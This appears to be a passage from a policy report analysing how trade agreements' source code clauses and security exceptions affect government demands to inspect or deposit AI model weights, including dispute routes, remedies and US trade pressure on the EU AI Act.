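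In USTR's *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026), the United States proposes that WTO members adopt an authoritative interpretation of the security articles in GATT, GATS and TRIPS. Under the wording quoted in IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026), when a government invokes a security exception, a panel "would not review that invocation" and would only note it. The proposal seems unlikely to get the votes of three-quarters of WTO members, which it needs. When members adopted the Russian report, the EU said the American reading had no basis in the WTO agreements, and Canada, Mexico and Australia also supported a panel's power to review.

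The American reading fits the grammar, as the panel in the Russia case admitted, but it makes the list of circumstances pointless. Another panel would probably review the claim. If the United States challenged a foreign weight-access rule, however, the other government could invoke security and cite the American argument in its defense.

### Agreements that drop the list

Source code clauses are in regional agreements, and each of those has its own security article. Some are much wider than the WTO's.

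| Agreement | What the government must show | Would peacetime testing of a friendly country's model fit? |
|---|---|---|
| GATT Article XXI | Nuclear materials, arms or military supply, war or international emergency | Probably not |
| GATS Article XIV bis | Nuclear materials, military supply, war or international emergency | Probably not |
| EU agreements with Canada (CETA) and the UK | Much the same list, with a wider military category | Probably not, unless the armed forces use the model |
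| RCEP (15 Asia-Pacific countries) | The GATT list, plus national emergencies and protection of critical infrastructure | Yes for cyberattacks, probably not for biological weapons |
| USMCA Article 32.2 and CPTPP Article 29.2 | Only that it considers the measure necessary for its essential security interests or its peace and security obligations | Probably, if it explains the danger in good faith |

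A panel under USMCA or the CPTPP could not reason as the panel in the Russian case did, because the security exceptions in those agreements contain no list to apply. It could still ask whether the government was acting in good faith and whether the interest was essential. The free trade agreement between the United States and South Korea has similar wording, but a footnote adds that a panel must find the exception satisfied once a government invokes it. USMCA has no such footnote, which suggests that its panels keep some power of review. The United States would reply that the footnote begins "for greater certainty" and so only states what the wording already means.

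Large-scale cyberattacks and biological weapons threaten a country's population, so they concern essential security on any reasonable definition. A regulator with test results like those on cyberattacks should be able to satisfy a panel under either agreement. The security exception matters most under the CPTPP, which has no provision allowing regulators to read source code. If Canada ordered a British developer to show the code of a mass-market model, the security article might be a better defence than the general exceptions, because Canada would not have to rule out black-box testing as an alternative.

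RCEP's security exception mentions communications, power and water systems, whether public or private. RCEP doesn't ban governments from demanding source code, so its members would need the exception only if an access rule broke another commitment, such as one on services. The EU's agreements stay closer to the WTO text. CETA extends the military category to technology and to supplies for a "security establishment", which could include an intelligence agency, but not to software sold to the public.

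### Does weight access fit the WTO list?

A model that a developer hosts and sells over the internet is probably a service, so GATS would usually apply. The nuclear category covers measures "relating to" nuclear materials, and the panel in the Russia case read that phrase as requiring a "close and genuine relationship" between the measure and its aim. A rule that let evaluators test only whether a model helps people enrich uranium might qualify, but a general access rule would not. Biological and cyber risks are outside the category, however serious they are.

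The military category applies to services that provision a military establishment. It could therefore cover the testing of a model that the regulating country's army uses, but not of a chatbot for the public. If a model came inside a physical product, GATT's arms category would also be available, and a government could argue that software able to attack power grids is an "implement of war". That argument would be weak for a product that most customers use to write emails and code.

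That leaves war or an international emergency. If the EU demanded weights from an American developer while the two sides were on ordinary terms, even with a dispute over tariffs, their relations would be far from a breakdown. The steel and origin marking panels found no emergency in relations that were considerably worse.

The EU would do better to cite its relations with Russia as the emergency. The emergency does not have to involve the complaining country, and the origin marking panel accepted that a war between other states can create one. The EU could argue that the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 began an emergency, that Russian hackers could use American models against European power companies, and that evaluators need the weights to find out what those models can do. An inspection order that gave these reasons might pass the plausibility test. The argument would be weaker for biological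 weapons, unless the EU had evidence that a hostile state was seeking AI help to develop them.

The deposit rule would be much harder to defend this way, because it covers weak models too and would continue after the emergency ended. A permanent duty that never mentions the emergency looks like ordinary product regulation. The AI Act would have a similar problem, since its stated reasons are the internal market, health, safety and fundamental rights.

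A government could also invoke the exception after a disaster. A pandemic that someone started with a model's help might count as "general instability" under the Russian panel's definition, although the origin marking panel would have asked whether the pandemic had ruptured relations between states. But access rules are meant to find dangerous models before anyone uses them, so a defence available only after an attack is of little use.

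### What does the security label cost?

The security exception would help the deposit rule most, because a panel would not compare that rule with testing on the developer's own systems. The inspection rule already has a good defence under the general exceptions, so a government would gain little from calling it a security measure and would take on the drawbacks of doing so.

Article XXI lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security, and a regulator might use this to keep classified test results from the panel. But the government would still have to explain the danger, and it would need published results if the security claim failed and it had to argue the general exceptions instead. Although a government can plead both, arguments about strategic rivalry would weaken its health defence, as arguments about energy security weakened the American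 defence on morals.

Foreign developers would also have more reason to fear that the weights would reach an intelligence service. Their home governments could respond by banning the export of weights and defend the ban under the same exception. They might also seek compensation. In 1947 the American delegate said that a government harmed by a valid security measure could not call it a violation but should still be able to seek redress "of some kind".

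The greatest drawback may be that other governments would copy the argument. If the EU could demand an ally's weights in peacetime by calling the demand a security measure, China could demand deposits from American and European developers on the same grounds, and a panel would not compare alternatives in either case. In a July 2026 note, Naidu warns that a fully self-judging Article XXI would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that most developing countries could not use. A small country could invoke the exception but could not easily withstand the retaliation that might follow.

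Until recently, governments mostly refrained from invoking the security exception. The panel in the Russia transit dispute surveyed earlier uses of the emergency provision and found that a large majority concerned armed conflict or acute crisis. A government that wanted to preserve that restraint could defend routine testing under the general exceptions and keep the security exception for an order made during an actual crisis, with an end date.

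## Who could bring a case, and what would follow?

A government has to defend its access rule only if another government objects. Which governments can object, and under which treaty, depends on where the developer is based and who owns its software.

### Which agreement would apply?

The table shows which governments have promised not to demand source code from developers in eight home countries. It covers the main agreements between those countries, plus Mexico. France appears as part of the EU, which makes trade policy and brings cases for all its members.

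| Developer's home | Governments bound by a source code clause | Governments without one |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Canada and Mexico (USMCA), Japan (2019 digital trade agreement) | EU, UK, China, Korea, Singapore |
| China | None | All the others |
| United Kingdom | EU, Japan, Singapore, Canada (the last through the CPTPP) | United States, China |
| France (EU) | UK, Japan, Singapore, Korea | United States, China, and Canada until the 2026 agreement takes effect |
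| Canada | United States and Mexico (USMCA), Japan, Singapore and the UK (CPTPP) | China, Korea, and the EU until the 2026 agreement takes effect |
| Japan | United States, EU, UK, Canada, Singapore | China, Korea |
| Korea | EU, Singapore | United States, China, Japan |
| Singapore | EU, UK, Korea, Canada, Japan | United States, China |

Some of these promises have limited force. The CPTPP applies between the UK and an older member only once that member has ratified the UK's accession. The EU and Korea finished negotiating their agreement in March 2025, and *The EU-Singapore Digital Trade Agreement* (Ruiz Diaz, 2025) describes its provisions as similar to those in the Singapore agreement. The 2019 agreement between the United States and Japan has no panel procedure, so neither side can take a breach to a tribunal.

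Source code clauses are missing where they would matter most. An American complaint against the EU would have to rely on the WTO agreements, and no source code clause protects Chinese developers anywhere. RCEP, the regional agreement that includes China, Japan, Korea and Singapore, has a chapter on electronic commerce, but governments can't take disputes about that chapter to a panel.

It is also uncertain how keen the United States would be to enforce its own clauses. Jones, Collins and colleagues point out in *Written evidence* to a House of Lords committee that the US government withdrew its support for source code clauses in October 2023 because they left too little room to regulate AI. The present administration has taken a different position, and a later one could change it again.

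### Whose software is it?

The clauses protect software according to who owns it, not who wrote it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company, Alphabet, is American. If a British company in the group owned a model's code, the UK could complain to the EU under their trade agreement, but the agreement would not protect code owned by an American company. Ownership would depend on contracts within the group, which outsiders rarely see.

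A developer might therefore consider moving its code to a subsidiary in a better-protected country. USMCA makes this fairly easy, because it counts any company organised under Canadian law as Canadian. The EU–UK agreement also requires "substantive business operations" in the company's home country, so a British shell company would not qualify, but a British subsidiary with a large research office probably would.

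The plan could fail because of its timing. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong subsidiary before challenging Australia's plain packaging law under an investment treaty. In 2015 the tribunal dismissed the claim as an abuse of rights because the company had restructured when the dispute was already foreseeable. That ruling doesn't bind a trade panel, but the regulator would cite it.

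The developer would also need a government to bring the case, and Britain might not want to challenge the EU over a subsidiary whose profits go to California.

A developer's corporate structure can also remove treaty protection. If an American developer's Irish subsidiary owned the code, the code would belong to an EU company, and the EU's treaties do not protect EU companies from the EU. The subsidiary could still challenge the order in the EU courts.

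### Can a WTO ruling be made to stick?

WTO members normally adopt a panel report unless they all agree to reject it, and adoption makes it binding on the parties. An appeal suspends adoption until the Appellate Body finishes its work. Since the Appellate Body has no members, a losing government can block adoption indefinitely by appealing, which trade lawyers call appealing "into the void".

The dispute over American clean energy subsidies shows how this works. China complained in March 2024, and the panel ruled in its favour on 30 January 2026. The Trade Representative's office rejected the result the same day and called existing WTO rules "inadequate" to deal with excess capacity (USTR, 2026). The United States appealed on 23 February. Naidu argues that the quality of a government's legal defence matters less when it can keep its measure either way. Brazil has proposed that members start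 by promising not to appeal into the void, but the promise would be political, and the United States has shown no sign of making it.

Some governments have agreed on a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), under which arbitrators hear appeals in disputes between its members. Members include the EU, the UK, China, Canada, Japan and Singapore, but not the United States. In a technology dispute in July 2025, MPIA arbitrators largely sided with the EU against China over Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing abroad. Governments outside the MPIA can agree to arbitrate a single appeal, as Turkey and the EU did over medicines.

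A Chinese or British complaint against the EU's access rules could therefore end in a binding ruling, while an American one might not. The EU criticises appeals into the void, but it made one in 2020 after losing a case to Russia, which was not in the MPIA. The United States could block a ruling against S. 2938 by appealing into the void. However, EU law has allowed the Commission since 2021 to impose countermeasures when an opponent blocks a ruling this way, so the United States could still face them.

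### Panels under regional agreements

Regional panels have no appeal stage, so a losing government could not block the result by appealing. But governments seldom use these panels, and the few cases have mostly concerned farming, fishing, cars and labour rights. The first government to bring a source code case would have no earlier ruling on the clause to rely on.

The first arbitration under the EU–UK trade agreement is the closest guide to how such a case might end. The UK had closed its North Sea waters to fishing for sandeels, small fish that seabirds eat, and the EU objected. In May 2025 the tribunal accepted the scientific basis for the closure but found that the UK had not properly weighed its costs for EU fishing in English waters. The UK had to reconsider its decision but did not have to reopen the fishery. If a regulator lost because it had explained an access order badly, it might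 be able to issue a new one with better reasoning.

Winning a case does not ensure that the losing country will comply. In January 2023 a USMCA panel upheld Mexico's and Canada's reading of the rules on how much of a car must come from North America. More than two years later, the United States had still not changed its practice.

### What does a loss cost?

A WTO panel that finds a breach recommends that the government bring its rule into line with the agreement. The government gets a reasonable period to do this, with 15 months as the usual guideline. If it doesn't comply in time, the two sides can negotiate compensation, usually lower trade barriers elsewhere. If they can't agree, the winner may ask permission to retaliate, for example with tariffs, up to the value of the trade it is losing.

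That value might be close to zero for the inspection rule. Arbitrators compare actual trade with what it would have been if the government had complied, and a developer that tolerates an inspection keeps selling. If the deposit rule drove out a developer that earned €2 billion a year in the country, the permitted retaliation could approach €2 billion a year. A regulator could clearly break a source code clause and face almost no penalty, as long as the developer stayed.

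Small countries struggle to use the retaliation rights they win. After *US – Gambling*, Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year, and in 2007 the arbitrators allowed $21 million. They let Antigua suspend its protection of American intellectual property, because tariffs on American goods would have hurt Antigua's economy more than the American one.

The United States also began withdrawing its promise to open its gambling market, which GATS allows if the government compensates the members affected. If the EU lost a case over weights, it could try the same with its promise on computer services. But it would have to offer something of similar value to every member with a significant interest, which is a lot to give up to save one rule.

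WTO remedies do not cover past losses. Judging by the clean energy case, a panel and a 15-month compliance period could together take about three years. A developer that had deposited several generations of weights by then would get no damages. A complainant could argue that keeping the copies continued the breach and that the government must delete them, but no panel has ruled on such an argument.

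Investment treaties are the main exception, since many of them let a company sue a government directly and recover past losses. An American developer could use the old US investment treaty with Poland only against Poland, but the European Commission, not Poland, demands access to general-purpose models. Poland would be more exposed to a claim if one of its own authorities asked to see the code of a high-risk system.

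### Tariffs without a tribunal

The United States has a quicker way to object. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets the Trade Representative investigate a foreign practice and respond with tariffs or restrictions on services. The practice need not break any treaty if the Trade Representative finds that it is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. In 2020 a WTO panel ruled that American tariffs on China under Section 301 broke GATT, but the United States appealed that report too, to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear appeals.

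A presidential memorandum of February 2025 told officials to consider such action against foreign measures designed to transfer money or intellectual property from American companies to a foreign government or its favoured firms. The deposit rule would fit that description much better than the inspection rule. In December 2025 the Trade Representative's office threatened to restrict European service companies in retaliation for EU digital rules, and named the French AI developer Mistral as a possible target.

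The office also publishes an annual list of foreign trade barriers. An entry has no legal force, but it makes an industry complaint official and can support a later Section 301 case. In October 2025, the technology trade group CCIA complained about forced disclosure of model weights, the kind of complaint companies want on the list.

Canada's digital services tax shows how fast this pressure can work. The United States started formal USMCA consultations over the tax in August 2024, but no panel ruled. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks because of the tax, and Canada dropped it within days.

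The EU has been more resistant to US pressure. In April 2025 the United States asked the Commission to pause the AI Act or at least amend the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, including by strengthening trade secret protection (Bertuzzi 2025, MLex). American officials also sent their objections to several European governments (The Star, *US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, 2025), and refused to lower tariffs on European steel and aluminium unless the EU eased some of its rules. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, answered, "We are going to protect our tech sovereignty" (Bloomberg, *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules*).

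By November 2025 the Commission was considering softer rules after pressure from the American government and large technology companies (Nolan, 2025, *EU considers weakening landmark AI Act amid pressure from Trump*). That month it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems but kept the power to examine general-purpose models. American pressure was not the only reason for the delay, because European companies had also asked for one and the technical standards were late.

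Pressure may affect enforcement more than the text of the law. The Irish Times (2026) reported that officials carefully weigh any decision to fine a large technology company because Trump has warned he could respond with tariffs. The same caution could make the Commission slower to demand weights from an American developer, although nothing published shows that it has.

### The USMCA review

USMCA required its three members to decide in July 2026 whether to extend the agreement for another 16 years. The United States declined, citing "shortcomings" (Van Dyk, 2026, *U.S. declines CUSMA renewal, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*). The agreement will expire in 2036 unless the members extend it (CBS News, 2026, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*), and they must now review it every year. Any member can leave on six months' notice.

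Mendoza (2026), in *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, reported that in early November the agreement was still in force but not renewed, and that the United States was still charging 50% tariffs on about $20 billion of Canadian goods.

ICPA found no formal proposal to protect weights, but the United States could make one at any of the yearly reviews. The threat of tariffs might lead Canada and Mexico to accept a ban on government demands for weights, which they would otherwise refuse. The three governments could extend the treaty's protection to weights without amending it, because their trade ministers can jointly issue an interpretation of "source code" that binds future panels.

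### How a source code clause changed the AI Act

The best documented case of a source code clause shaping AI law involved no dispute or threat. On 9 April 2021, as the European Commission was finishing its proposal for the AI Act, its trade department sent a note about the draft to the digital policy department, which was writing it. The EU–UK trade agreement had then applied for just over three months.

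Most Favoured Nation, a trade newsletter, reproduces the account by the news site Euractiv. The trade officials thanked their colleagues for already amending the requirements on technical documentation, so they had evidently raised concerns before. The draft still gave "full" access to source code to notified bodies auditing a developer's quality management, and to the authorities that police products on the market. The officials asked for narrower wording in both places, to avoid an excessively broad interpretation, and for auditors and authorities to be bound to secrecy. The proposal the Commission published on 21 April contained all these changes.

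The public knows about the note because in June 2022 Kristina Irion, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, requested the trade department's documents from the previous five years on digital trade and source code, algorithms, trade secrets or AI. Officials asked her to clarify the request and then extended their deadline, and the website that hosts the correspondence marks the request as partially successful (Irion, 2022, *Legal assessment of digital trade/ e-commerce chapters in EU FTAs*). Euractiv published its article, *How trade commitments narrowed EU rules to access AI's source codes*, in 2023.

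The clause protects only software that British companies own, but it led the drafters to narrow access to everyone's code, including that of American developers with no such treaty protection. A separate rule for British software would have been awkward to administer and hard to defend against a charge of discrimination.

The change was small, and authorities kept their access to code. The note also reached the Commission's drafters before Parliament or the member states had seen the proposal. Both facts count against Domínguez de Olazábal's claim that trade commitments forced legislators to scale back their ambitions, and against a similar claim by Jones and colleagues. The new wording did not remove the legal risk, because the EU–UK permission covers "public safety with regard to users online", which hardly describes inspecting hiring software for discrimination.

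Later changes went further, though no published document links them to trade law. The 2021 proposal would have let auditors see source code where necessary. The final Act instead lets them examine the trained model and its parameters, including the weights, once other reasonable checks have failed. Trade agreements protect source code but probably not weights.

The record is incomplete. When a non-governmental organisation separately requested the trade department's papers on the Act, the Commission identified 14 documents but withheld all or part of four. According to the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission’s refusal to give full public access*, the Commission argued that negotiating partners could use the contents to their own advantage. It released more in September 2024, after the Act had become law, but kept some passages secret.

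By 2026 the Commission was less cautious. Its draft regulation on model evaluations explicitly covered access to weights and hosting infrastructure, and the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI rules, welcomed it for that reason. The Commission kept both in the final text.
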